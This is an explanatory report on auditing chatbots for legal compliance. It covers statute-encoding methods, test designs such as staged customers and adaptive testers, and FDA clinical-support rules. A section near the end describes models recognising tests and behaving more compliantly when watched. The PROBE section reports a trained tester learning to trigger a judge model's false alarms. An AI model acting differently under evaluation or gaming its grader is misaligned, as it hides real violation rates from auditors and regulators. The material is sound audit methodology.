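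Xu and colleagues tested several models on sentences from Australian statements. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On the approval criterion, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.855 and DeepSeek-R1 0.837. CALLM, a much smaller model that the team had trained on the rubrics, scored 0.786, partly because it rejected damaged sentences that had lost the words "approved by". CALLM had the highest average across all nine criteria, at 0.639, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with examples. Approval was the easiest criterion for most models. None scored above 0.518 on whether a sentence describes how the company assesses the effectiveness of its measures.

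### Code-as-Auditor

An expert can write one such tree in an afternoon, but a whole regulation may need hundreds. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, had GPT-5 write them as computer code. The code for each provision has three parts: a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for complying with it, and its effect on other provisions. The third part handles exceptions. In Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), for example, Article 15(3) is an exception to the consent requirement in Article 15(1). The program then applies a simple formula to every provision:

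violation = the provision applies AND its compliance condition is not met

A case counts as compliant only if the program finds no violation anywhere in the tree. While GPT-5 writes the code, a second prompt scores each draft from 0 to 5 on five points, such as whether every question has a yes-or-no answer and whether the code reflects the exceptions. Ten rounds worked best. After 14 rounds, the F1 score on Korean cases had fallen by 16.3 points, which the paper attributes to overly deductive reasoning that strayed from the facts.

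The code also produces a checklist. For each case, a model expands every item into questions about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where, following a scheme from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. One Korean agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not describe the arrangement on its website until October 2021. The law requires such details to be available at any time. A model that judged the case directly found the disclosure and concluded that the agency had complied. Code-as-Auditor asked a factual question, whether the agency had disclosed the details, and a counterfactual one, whether it had done so in June 2020. Because the second answer was no, the program reported a violation. Each question can also be answered "None", which means the record doesn't contain the answer.

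In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions for every method. The other encodings included first-order logic and a list of five features of each information flow. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | EU AI Act | GDPR | PIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, with no encoding | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best rival encoding | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
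| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The encoding clearly helps a weak model. Direct prompting found 96 per cent of the violations of the AI Act, but its low F1 score means that most of the violations it reported were false alarms. Code-as-Auditor still has this problem on the Korean cases, which come from 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator. It found 80 per cent of the violations, but its F1 score of 55.3 implies that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. Its advantage over stronger models is small. It answered 92.0 per cent of questions about US telemarketing rules correctly, compared with 90.7 per cent for GPT-5.

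These tests used written descriptions of cases. To use the method in an output audit, the auditor would have to supply both the chatbot's answer and the facts of the test case. Code-as-Auditor reports no violation when the evidence for one is missing, because it places the burden of proof on the accuser. That rule may suit a tribunal, but an auditor who counts missing evidence as compliance will report too low a violation rate. The audit should instead treat "None" as a third result, alongside pass and fail, and the auditor should ask the deployer for the missing fact.

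### Missing facts and precedence in ContextLens

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on missing facts. For example, most models will call a user's consent to ChatGPT's terms valid, but if the user is a young child in the EU, the GDPR requires a parent or guardian to authorise it. ContextLens therefore lets the model answer "not sure" to questions about individual provisions and lists the provisions that received that answer next to the verdict.

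For the GDPR, the system sorts the provisions into four levels. The first is scope, because the other provisions are relevant only if the regulation applies. The second covers special conditions, such as those for children, health data and transfers abroad. The third covers the common provisions on lawful grounds, duties and rights, and the fourth covers the general principles. GPT-4o proposed the sorting, and three of the researchers checked it. If two levels give different verdicts, the system uses the verdict from the higher level. For the AI Act, the system follows the questions of an online compliance checker.

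The test set contained 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases, and the table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |

ContextReasoner, a small model trained on such cases, scored 84.3 per cent on the AI Act and 92.2 per cent on the GDPR. ContextLens beat ContextReasoner on the AI Act without any training, but on the GDPR it lowered the scores of the three reasoning models in the table by six to ten points. That loss is considerable, because a program that always answered "prohibited" would have scored 76 per cent on the GDPR.

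In one of the failures, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told its users, which the dataset labels as permitted. Gemini found no consent and no legal obligation, and could not determine whether a contract made the processing necessary. ContextLens concluded that no lawful ground existed and returned "prohibited". It treated the missing fact as counting against the company, whereas Code-as-Auditor would have assumed compliance. The GDPR arguably supports ContextLens, since Article 5(2) requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and Li and colleagues think the label may be wrong. They also found unknown factors in nearly every benchmark case, between five and seven on average. An auditor who writes test cases quickly will probably leave out just as many facts.

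The order of precedence could let the system permit something that meets a special condition in one article but is forbidden by another. A company that processes health data, for example, needs both a condition from Article 9 and a lawful ground from Article 6, and it must also follow the principles in Article 5. It would be safer to let the higher level override the others only where the text creates a real exception, and otherwise to require a pass on every level.

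### Generating cases from a statute

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, generated test cases from the AI Act and the GDPR. They arranged the laws as trees with a clause at each node, then joined the clauses along each path from the top to a leaf to form a seed. For each seed, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one prohibited and one permitted scenario, with parties, facts and arguments on both sides. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR.

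Half of the cases served for training and half for testing. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | AI Act (% correct) | GDPR (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Best general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Best safety classifier, RSafe | 59.3 | 68.0 |
| Compliance Reasoner, which the team trained | 66.9 | 77.3 |

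DeepSeek-V3.1 generated these cases but could barely distinguish its own lawful stories from its unlawful ones. Many of the stories may lack the fact that determines whether they are lawful, or have the wrong label, which would weaken Hu and colleagues' conclusion that current models struggle with legal compliance. Three doctoral students rated 50 cases per law at over 95 per cent for fit with the provision, coherence and relevance, but Hu and colleagues don't report that the students judged for themselves whether the cases were lawful. Compliance Reasoner was trained on cases from the same model, so it may partly have learned patterns in that model's writing.

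The seeds also come from every chapter, including articles of the AI Act that a chatbot's answer can hardly breach, such as those that set up a European board of regulators or amend a regulation on aviation security. The method is still a good way to make sure an audit tests every branch of a rule, provided that a lawyer first removes the irrelevant branches and later checks the labels.

### Standards without a threshold

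Question 5 in the approval tree asks whether two other routes were impracticable, but the rubric does not explain how to tell. "Impracticable" is an open-textured standard, meaning one so general that applying it takes judgment. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a sign that forbids vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial.

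Rules on what companies may tell their customers contain many broad terms, such as FINRA's requirement that communications be "fair and balanced." To test for this, an auditor needs a more specific criterion, such as requiring any answer that quotes a fund's return to warn that the investor can lose money. The rule doesn't state that criterion, so the auditor has supplied it, along with a threshold for how prominent the warning must be.

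That choice can determine the result, even when the law and the answers stay the same. Suppose that 8 of a brokerage chatbot's 200 answers contain no warning and another 22 put one at the end, below a long list of past returns. If a warning anywhere is enough, 4 per cent of the answers fail. If it has to appear next to the returns, 15 per cent fail.

Someone therefore has to choose the threshold, justify it and record it. The record should name the person who chose it and the date, cite the guidance, decisions or legal advice behind it, and give the violation rate under at least one plausible alternative threshold. The threshold is best chosen before anyone has seen the outputs, since a deployer who chooses afterwards can pick whichever one gives a good result. A deployer with enough staff could also use two thresholds, pass or fail the clear cases at either end, and send the rest to a lawyer.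 This costs more but avoids presenting doubtful cases as certain.

*Closing the Loop* argues that part of an open-textured analysis can still be checked formally, such as whether an argument addresses all the required factors in the right order. A program could likewise check whether a comparison of two investments mentions safety, insurance and fluctuation. This would catch serious omissions but would not show that the answer is balanced, because a chatbot can mention every factor and still play down the risks.

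Thresholds can also become outdated while the wording of the standard stays the same. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) looks at German hospitals, which may perform certain operations only if they expect to reach a minimum number. Health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that could still perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A cut-off fitted to the first year's decisions would have predicted the last year's poorly, and Bae treats this as a point where encoding should stop.

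### Whether to encode the law at all

Encoding legal text as a decision tree makes verdicts repeatable, because the same facts always follow the same branches, and a lawyer who disagrees can point to the branch in dispute. A tree also checks provisions that nobody was thinking about. In one of Code-as-Auditor's examples, the case description presented a data breach, and GPT-5 focused on security failures. It missed a separate ban on processing residents' registration numbers, which the program found because it tests each provision on its own.

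The main objection is that whoever encodes a rule decides what it means, without a court's authority to do so. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, illustrate this with an invented provision. Personal data "has to be deleted if" (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure. The text has neither "and" nor "or" between the two conditions. Let *b* mean that a legal basis for keeping the data exists, *p* that the period has expired and *e* that the person has requested erasure. The two readings are:

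- Reading A, either condition is enough: the data may stay if *b* AND NOT (*p* OR *e*)
- Reading B, both are necessary: the data may stay if *b* AND NOT (*p* AND *e*)

Readings A and B differ whenever a legal basis exists and exactly one of the two conditions is met. If a hospital's retention period ended last month and the patient has made no request, a chatbot that says "We may keep your records" is wrong under reading A and right under reading B.

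The same problem occurs with real laws. Vernie and Grabmair had nine models encode ten EU provisions, including the articles on misleading practices in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. They then used a logic solver to search for cases on which two encodings disagreed. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. Encodings with similar structures did not always produce similar verdicts. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) reports the same result for some decision models of Dutch planning law.

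Some of the differences were mistakes, but others reflected legal disputes. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, with an exception that mentions "lawfully acquired" datasets and law enforcement. Four models encoded this as exempting any police use. Another four exempted police use only if the data had been acquired lawfully. Commentators disagree about the same clause. An auditor who had used only one of these models would have received a tree with no sign of the dispute. Comparing several encodings helps, though it cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

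People disagree in this way too. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders produced different versions of the Australian Copyright Act unless they had first agreed on its key terms. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point that models may apply even clearly written rules differently. Leaving the law unencoded does not avoid the problem, because a judge who reads the statute afresh for each answer still has to decide whether (a) and (b) are alternatives. The judge may decide differently from one answer to the next and leave no record of the decision.

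On balance, the objection affects how auditors should report their results more than whether they should encode legal text as criteria. An auditor can defend the claim "this answer fails criterion 14, which follows reading A" but often can't defend "this answer is illegal". Where serious commentators disagree, the auditor can mark the outputs under both readings and report both rates.

An encoding also needs a test that does not depend on its author. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their verification loop does not show that the code preserves the statute's meaning. Bae argues that a program can score well just because it encodes the same reading of the law as its grader, and therefore compares programs with records of real decisions. Such records are plentiful for tax and company status, but few courts have yet ruled on chatbot answers, so for most criteria in an output audit, review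 by a second lawyer is probably the best available check.

### When rules conflict or change

When legal rules conflict, a higher law traditionally prevails over a lower one, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. These maxims settle many conflicts within one legal system, and often the statute itself contains an answer. For example, the UK ban on telling bank customers about suspicious transaction reports seems to conflict with their right to see their personal data, but data protection law exempts information that would prejudice the investigation of crime. If the auditor encodes the ban and the right of access but not the exemption, the chatbot fails whether it discloses a report or withholds it.

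ContextLens does not address conflicts between regulations, and no general rule determines which of two countries' laws takes precedence. The auditor can keep separate criteria for each country and specify the customer's location in each test case. If both countries' laws apply to the same answer and their requirements conflict, a lawyer has to decide, and the auditor should record the decision as carefully as they would record a threshold.

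Changes in the law cause errors that are harder to notice. Bae's main example is the Korean definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which determines access to tax benefits and public contracts. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. If a bank's model used only the main text in 2017, it would have wrongly classified some of these firms as no longer qualifying.

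Bae compared an encoding of the rules with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. Including the transitional provision raised the encoding's agreement with the disclosures from 83 to 86 per cent to 89 to 90 per cent. It was still disputed whether firms that lost their status in 2018 could claim a further three years' grace. Bae read the rules as saying they could not, which matched the disclosures in 130 of the 189 cases where this reading made a difference.

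Each criterion needs a start date, an end date if it has one, and a link to the version of the legal text it is based on, including any transitional provisions. Each test case also needs a date. When a rule changes, the auditor can find the criteria that depend on it, revise them and rerun their test cases. The auditor keeps the old versions to judge answers the chatbot gave before the change.

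## Obtaining the outputs: test questions, staged customers and adaptive testers

The way an auditor puts a test case to the system affects which violations can appear. The table shows six methods, with a brokerage firm's chatbot as the example.

| Method | What the auditor does | A violation it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Puts the same list of questions to every system or version | It quotes a fund's returns without a warning |
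| Staged customer | Plays a customer with a personal history | It recommends a risky fund without asking when she needs the money |
| Paired prompts | Sends two prompts that differ in one attribute | It suggests different funds to a man and a woman with the same finances |
| Long conversation | Keeps talking for many turns | It stops mentioning the risk of loss after a while |
| Adaptive tester | Chooses each message in the light of the last answer | It places an order that the customer has not confirmed |
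| Sample of real traffic | Draws answers the chatbot gave to actual customers | It gives tax advice, for which nobody had written a test |

### Fixed question sets

A fixed set of questions is easy to repeat, and its results are comparable because every system gets the same questions. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, legal matters, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. The testers used a UK internet address and a clean browser, and reset their computer to the same starting point between runs. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers in all. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which meant giving clear warnings where they were needed.

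| Tool | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

In each subject area, one question contained a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One read, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it. Meta AI had the lowest overall score of the six tools, so an overall score is a poor guide to whether a tool will make a particular mistake. Deliberate errors are worth including in an audit because real customers often get their facts wrong, and carefully worded questions don't test how a tool responds to that.

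Which? did not apply a legal test. A saver who followed the bad advice might have broken the tax authority's rules, but the scores don't show whether the company behind the tool had broken any. The mark for ethical responsibility comes closest to a legal test, but the law doesn't necessarily require a warning that an expert would like to see. An auditor could score the same 228 answers against different criteria, such as whether an answer recommended a particular investment, which needs authorisation in the UK.

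Short questions without context are easy to write but can make a system look better than it is. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, from October 2026, put 26 such questions about hip replacement to five systems, once each. The versions of ChatGPT made no major errors. The paper warns that 26 answers per system are too few to rule out a clinically relevant error rate, and calls for standardised patient cases and repeated runs. Fixed question sets also become less useful over time, because a deployer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave similar ones wrong. It therefore makes sense to keep some questions secret and reword the rest from time to time.

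### Testing an instruction to comply

Deployers often try to secure compliance by telling the model what the law allows. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this approach on a question of medical law. In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and most devices need the FDA's permission before sale or are at least subject to its rules. The law exempts software that meets four criteria:

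1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA has long read the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or a treatment directive.

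The study covered GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each test began with an instruction that cast the model as a support tool, lacking FDA authorisation, in a doctor's office. The model was to support professionals without replacing or directing their judgment, and the instruction specified that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break this rule, especially in an emergency. The model then received three requests in the same chat: first one for advice on preventive care, then one describing an emergency, and finally a plea from a supposed intern who did not know what to do. Each of the five clinical settings had its own emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. The researchers ran every sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They counted an answer as "device-like" if it went beyond what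 the instruction allowed, for example by naming a specific treatment.

The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), repeated all the tests with a longer instruction that included 48 examples quoted from the FDA's guidance. The table gives the percentage of device-like answers.

| Request | GPT-4, short instruction | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short instruction | Llama-3, with examples |
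|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency | 100 | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| Intern's plea | 80 | 68 | 36 | 76 |

The examples did not lower the rates in emergencies. Llama-3's rate after the intern's plea rose from 36 to 76 per cent with the examples, but they may not have caused the rise. Each figure is based on 25 answers, and the journal version used releases of the models from both May and October 2024, so an update could account for part of the change. The plea was largely unnecessary, since a plain request got device-like answers from GPT-4 every time. An auditor should therefore try ordinary requests before putting much effort into clever ones.

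The zeros for preventive care are based only on the final text. With the short instruction, Llama-3 began four of these answers with device-like advice, then quickly replaced it with an apology that it couldn't help. A doctor would have seen the advice briefly, but an auditor who saved only the finished answers would miss it.

Weissman and colleagues describe all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, although the paper gives epinephrine and naloxone as the accepted treatments. The quality of the advice would not settle whether the software is legally a device, since correct treatment advice can make it one just as wrong advice can.

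The preprint called these answers non-compliant and "in violation of FDA's requirements". The journal version rightly dropped that language, because whether software is a device depends on its intended use, and the makers of most general-purpose models state that they don't intend them for medical advice. The guidance is also not binding. The study measured how often a model departed from an instruction based on the guidance, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on such an instruction to stay outside device law.

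These rates are out of date, because the study tested 2024 versions of the two models. Newer medical tests tend to measure something else. Coskun, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, put 24 questions about perforated ulcers, a surgical emergency, to five free chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.3 Instant. They rated the answers as information for surgeons and did not assess whether they were device-like. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2024 test on current models.

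### When the standard changes after the test

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance behind that test, and on 29 January it issued a corrected edition, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. Under the new version, a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

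Lawyers interpret this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* concludes that software with a single recommendation can now count as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that such software still fails the criterion, but that the FDA chooses not to regulate it and can reverse that choice. Their reading is closer to the FDA's wording. An auditor should record such an output as "fails, not currently enforced", so that nobody has to repeat the test if the FDA later decides to enforce the criterion.

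| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gets a list of treatments for a routine condition, with the basis for each | Not a device | Not a device |
| A doctor gets one antibiotic for a routine infection, the only appropriate choice | Device | Fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| A doctor gets a directive to treat sepsis at once | Device | Device |
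| A patient gets a treatment recommendation | Device | Device |

The change would make little difference to the results for GPT-4 and Llama-3. All five emergencies were time-critical, and the FDA still treats software for such decisions as a device because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Its examples include software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alert. The device-like answers about emergencies would therefore still count, including those that followed the intern's plea. Only the four pieces of preventive advice that Llama-3 showed and withdrew might now fall under the more lenient policy, depending on whether each was the only appropriate option and whether the doctor could review its basis.

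The study's instruction is also out of date for routine care, because it forbids some specific recommendations that the FDA would now tolerate. An auditor who reused it today would report failures with no regulatory consequence. The line between routine and urgent care is not always clear. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit from the new policy, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance has no rule for the periods in between, so an auditor would have to choose a threshold and record it.

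The fourth criterion may be harder for language models to meet than the third. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that a doctor can never review the basis of a model's recommendation, because the real basis is a calculation over probabilities and any explanation is just more generated text. If that were right, every language model that advised doctors would be a device, however it phrased its answers. But this standard seems stricter than the FDA's, whose guidance recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation, together with the patient information and sources behind a recommendation. The paper's point about citations is stronger. If a model cites a real study that does not support its advice, it gives the doctor a false basis to review, and an auditor can test for that.

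### Staged customers

Some duties concern what an adviser asks. A fixed question tests them poorly because it gives the customer's circumstances either at the start or not at all. Regulators dealt with this problem long before chatbots by sending people to pose as customers. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, sent mystery shoppers to bank branches, some posing as cautious investors and others as keen on risk. The AMF's *Results of the 2025 risk-averse and risk-loving mystery shopping campaigns* explains that the visits tested sales practices against MiFID II, the EU's rules on investment services. Its *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* reports that advisers questioned prospective clients less well than in the two previous campaigns and still presented fees too rarely.

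A language model can play the customer in the same way. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test for AI agents in finance, gives each simulated user a background, a way of speaking and a set of views. One persona is a retail investor who uses financial terms confidently but often imprecisely. The user opens with one vague idea, answers only what the agent directly asks, and objects to proposals that conflict with the user's views. The user can also end the conversation dissatisfied, and the simulator records why. An auditor could adapt this design to the brokerage chatbot by instructing the simulated customer that she plans to buy a house in six months and should mention this only if asked. The transcript would show a failure if the chatbot recommended a volatile fund without asking when she needs the money.

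The personal history can be much richer than that. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes synthetic bank customers based on real transaction data. A chatbot discussing an overdraft with such a customer has to handle an account with actual rent payments and late fees, which an auditor would struggle to invent convincingly. The bank would need a legal ground for using its customers' data this way and would have to make sure the synthetic customers don't reveal the real ones.

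Staged customers also make longer conversations practical. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combined different vulnerabilities and intentions into 30 user profiles. A simulated user with each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Some ended before the tenth turn, and continuing them to ten had a negligible effect on the results. This finding can help auditors plan a budget, but it does not show how a chatbot behaves after 50 turns, or when a customer returns a week later to a system that remembers the first conversation.

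The study reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many different models. Its results therefore describe the models without the instructions and filters that a company may add in its own app. Which? used the tools through a browser, as the public does. An output audit should normally do the same, since a deployer is responsible for what its customers receive. Direct access to the model is still useful for finding out whether a fault comes from the model or from something the deployer added.

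### Paired prompts

To test whether a chatbot treats people differently because of some characteristic, the auditor sends two prompts that are identical apart from that characteristic. For example, the auditor could send the brokerage chatbot "I'm Daniel, I earn £38,000 and I have £20,000 to invest. Which of your funds should I look at?" and then send the same prompt with "Danielle" in place of "Daniel".

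One answer to each prompt proves very little, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. The auditor has to send both versions many times and compare the totals. Suppose the chatbot suggests share funds in 45 of 60 answers to Daniel (75 per cent) and 30 of 60 to Danielle (50 per cent), a difference of 25 percentage points. The auditor would then compare two batches of 60 answers to Daniel to see how much the rate varies by chance. Several names for each sex are better than one, since a single name may also suggest an age, a class or an ethnic background.

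A difference between paired answers is evidence, but a lawyer still has to assess whether it breaks the law. The UK's Equality Act 2010, for example, generally bans businesses from treating a customer less favourably because of sex, so the lawyer would have to judge whether a safer list of funds is less favourable. Pairs are also useful where the law requires the answers to differ. If the only change is that the customer is 15 instead of 35, or that the person asking about Ms Keller's appointment is her employer, identical answers may be a violation.

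The method extends to whole conversations. The finance part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the question, the chatbot's first reply and the experts' marking scheme the same, and changes only the simulated client who follows up. This shows whether the client affects the quality of the advice, but not which trait is responsible if the clients differ in several ways at once. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to give two clients the same knowledge, manners and patience, and change only one characteristic.

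### Testers that adapt to the answers

A script cannot react if the chatbot says something unexpected. A skilled human tester can, but is expensive. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this job. It tested a flight-booking agent that could talk with customers, search for flights, hold seats, and make, change or cancel bookings. The agent had to follow 20 company policies, such as quoting prices only in US dollars, protecting passengers' data and getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The tester saw only what a customer would see.

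During training, the tester sent messages, and a set of checkers examined everything the agent had said and done. The tester then received a reward with four parts:

reward = violations found + progress + novelty + plausibility

Each policy has a severity between 0.5 and 4. The first violation of a policy in a conversation scores the policy's full severity, the second scores half, and later ones score nothing. Three violations of one policy with severity 4 therefore score 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 points, while single violations of two such policies score 8. Progress means reaching new stages, such as a booking. The novelty part gives more weight to policies that the tester has rarely seen broken. The plausibility part penalises messages that no customer would write, because a violation that only a bizarre message can trigger has little to do with ordinary use.

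The main measure was coverage, the number of policies that a tester caught the agent breaking at least once in 50 conversations.

| Tester | Policies found broken, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| Large untrained model | 7 |
| Large untrained model, given examples | 9 |
| Small trained model (best version) | 11 |
| Fixed scripts by an author who knew what triggers each policy | 11 |
| Large untrained model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

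Training clearly helped, even though the trained model had only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the large untrained ones had 30 billion. But the cooperative customer in the last row, which was not looking for violations, found violations of one more policy than the trained tester did, because it completed its bookings. A deployer without the means to train a tester could start more cheaply with simulated customers who complete their purchases.

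The number of violations does not measure coverage. A version rewarded for any violation, with no extra credit for new policies, produced the most violations but covered only seven policies. An auditor who reported the total would have made this test look the most thorough, although it was the least informative.

The first results were slightly inflated. A language model had judged compliance with four of the policies, and it agreed with two human annotators on only 40 per cent of 208 cases. One version of the tester had learned to trigger false alarms from the judge. Over its training, apparent failures to ask for confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a stricter check confirmed none of them. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with fixed programs, the best result fell from 12 policies to 11.

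Even the best trained tester rarely got beyond the first stage of a sale. More than 90 per cent of the agent's actions were searches, and in the main evaluation the three trained versions of the tester produced seven bookings and no cancellations. Several of the most serious policies apply only at the booking and cancellation stages. The agent neither broke nor followed these policies, so an audit report should list them as "not reached". Counting them as passes would give an agent credit for being unable to complete a booking.

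Some of the violations could not be seen in the conversation. When one customer asked for a flight without naming a departure airport, the agent asked for it, but had already broken its rules by running a search with that field missing. The transcript may be enough to audit a chatbot that only talks, but for an agent that acts, the auditor also needs the record of its actions, which normally only the deployer can provide.

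The trained tester also found violations in systems it was not trained on, though fewer. When a different model served as the booking agent, the tester found violations of eight of the 20 policies, compared with one for the fixed scripts. On τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, training raised coverage from two to three policies out of ten. These policies were rules for simulated companies, and the method has not yet been shown to work on financial or medical law. Because an adaptive tester searches for failures, its violation rate does not estimate how often ordinary customers encounter them.

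### Samples of real traffic

Records of real conversations are the best evidence of what customers ask and how they phrase it, including typing errors, half-finished questions and subjects the company didn't expect. A violation found in these records is more urgent than one found in a test, because people may already have acted on the answer.

Records of real conversations are limited to what has happened so far. A new chatbot has no conversations to sample, and a situation that arises once in 50,000 conversations will probably be absent from a sample of 500. The records may also lack the facts that decide whether an answer was lawful, such as whether the person who asked about Ms Keller's appointment was Ms Keller. They don't show what customers who found the chatbot useless and left after one message would have asked next. Because the conversations contain personal data, the deployer needs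 a lawful basis for giving them to an auditor and should remove whatever the auditor doesn't need.

The auditor can use real traffic to improve staged tests by reading a sample of conversations, noting the subjects and phrasings that the test set lacks, and writing new cases in which every relevant fact is known.

### Users, languages and situations outside the test set

Every set of prompts reflects the people who wrote it. The Which? questions came from a British address, in a clean browser with no earlier conversations, so they could not show how a tool answers someone whose preferences it has stored. The doctors' emergency scenarios in the 2024 study were textbook cases. Professional testers also tend to write clearly and know what to ask, unlike many of the customers consumer law protects most carefully, such as people who are ill, frightened, very old or very young.

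Auditors can easily forget to test in other languages. After the complaint about its chatbot, the clinic in Recklinghausen blocked the German word "Facharzt" in answers. If a patient writes in English or Turkish, the chatbot may reply in that language, and the filter would not block "board-certified plastic surgeon". An audit only in German could therefore find no violations while the original problem continued for patients who write in other languages. Auditors could start by translating the German test questions, but a speaker of each language should check them, because a literal translation may not resemble anything a patient would write.

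A grid makes such gaps visible. With 20 criteria, five types of user, four languages and two lengths of conversation, there are 20 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 800 combinations. Few auditors can test them all, and how many answers each one needs is a separate statistical question. The auditor can prioritize the combinations that are common or dangerous and list the untested ones in the report. A deployer who reads "no violations found" next to a list of untested languages is less likely to misunderstand the result.

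### Models that recognise a test

The violation rate in staged conversations is a fair estimate of the rate in real ones only if the system behaves the same way in both. Some recent models' written reasoning has included statements that a scenario looked like a test. A model that detects a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, and the audit would then understate the violation rate. A deployer could also cause this deliberately by routing an auditor's known account to a stricter version of its chatbot, much as Volkswagen's engine software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

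Test designers have begun to remove obvious clues that a conversation is a test. *FINCOSMOS* bars its simulated users from using evaluation terms such as "cutoff" and phrases typical of an AI assistant. PROBE's plausibility reward serves a similar purpose. Without it, the tester wrote long messages that read like reports and made narrow, repetitive opening requests. Auditors can also use ordinary accounts, spread their conversations over several weeks and not tell the deployer when they will start.

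A model may still recognise a test, but an auditor can measure whether that changes its behaviour. The auditor can run the same cases twice, once worded as a customer would write them and once with an opening line that announces a compliance test. If the violation rate is 6 per cent in the natural version and 1 per cent in the announced one, the system behaves differently when it has signs of a test, and the true rate for customers could be higher than 6 per cent. Similar rates are some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing staged conversations with real ones on the same subject avoids that problem, provided that the deployer does not choose which real conversations the auditor sees.

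## Judging the outputs: experts, general models and guard models

An auditor who has collected 200 answers must decide which ones comply. A legal expert can do this, or a general-purpose language model given the criterion in its prompt. A guard model, a classifier trained to flag forbidden text, is usually smaller and cheaper than a general-purpose model.

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Cost | Main weakness |
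|---|---|---|---|
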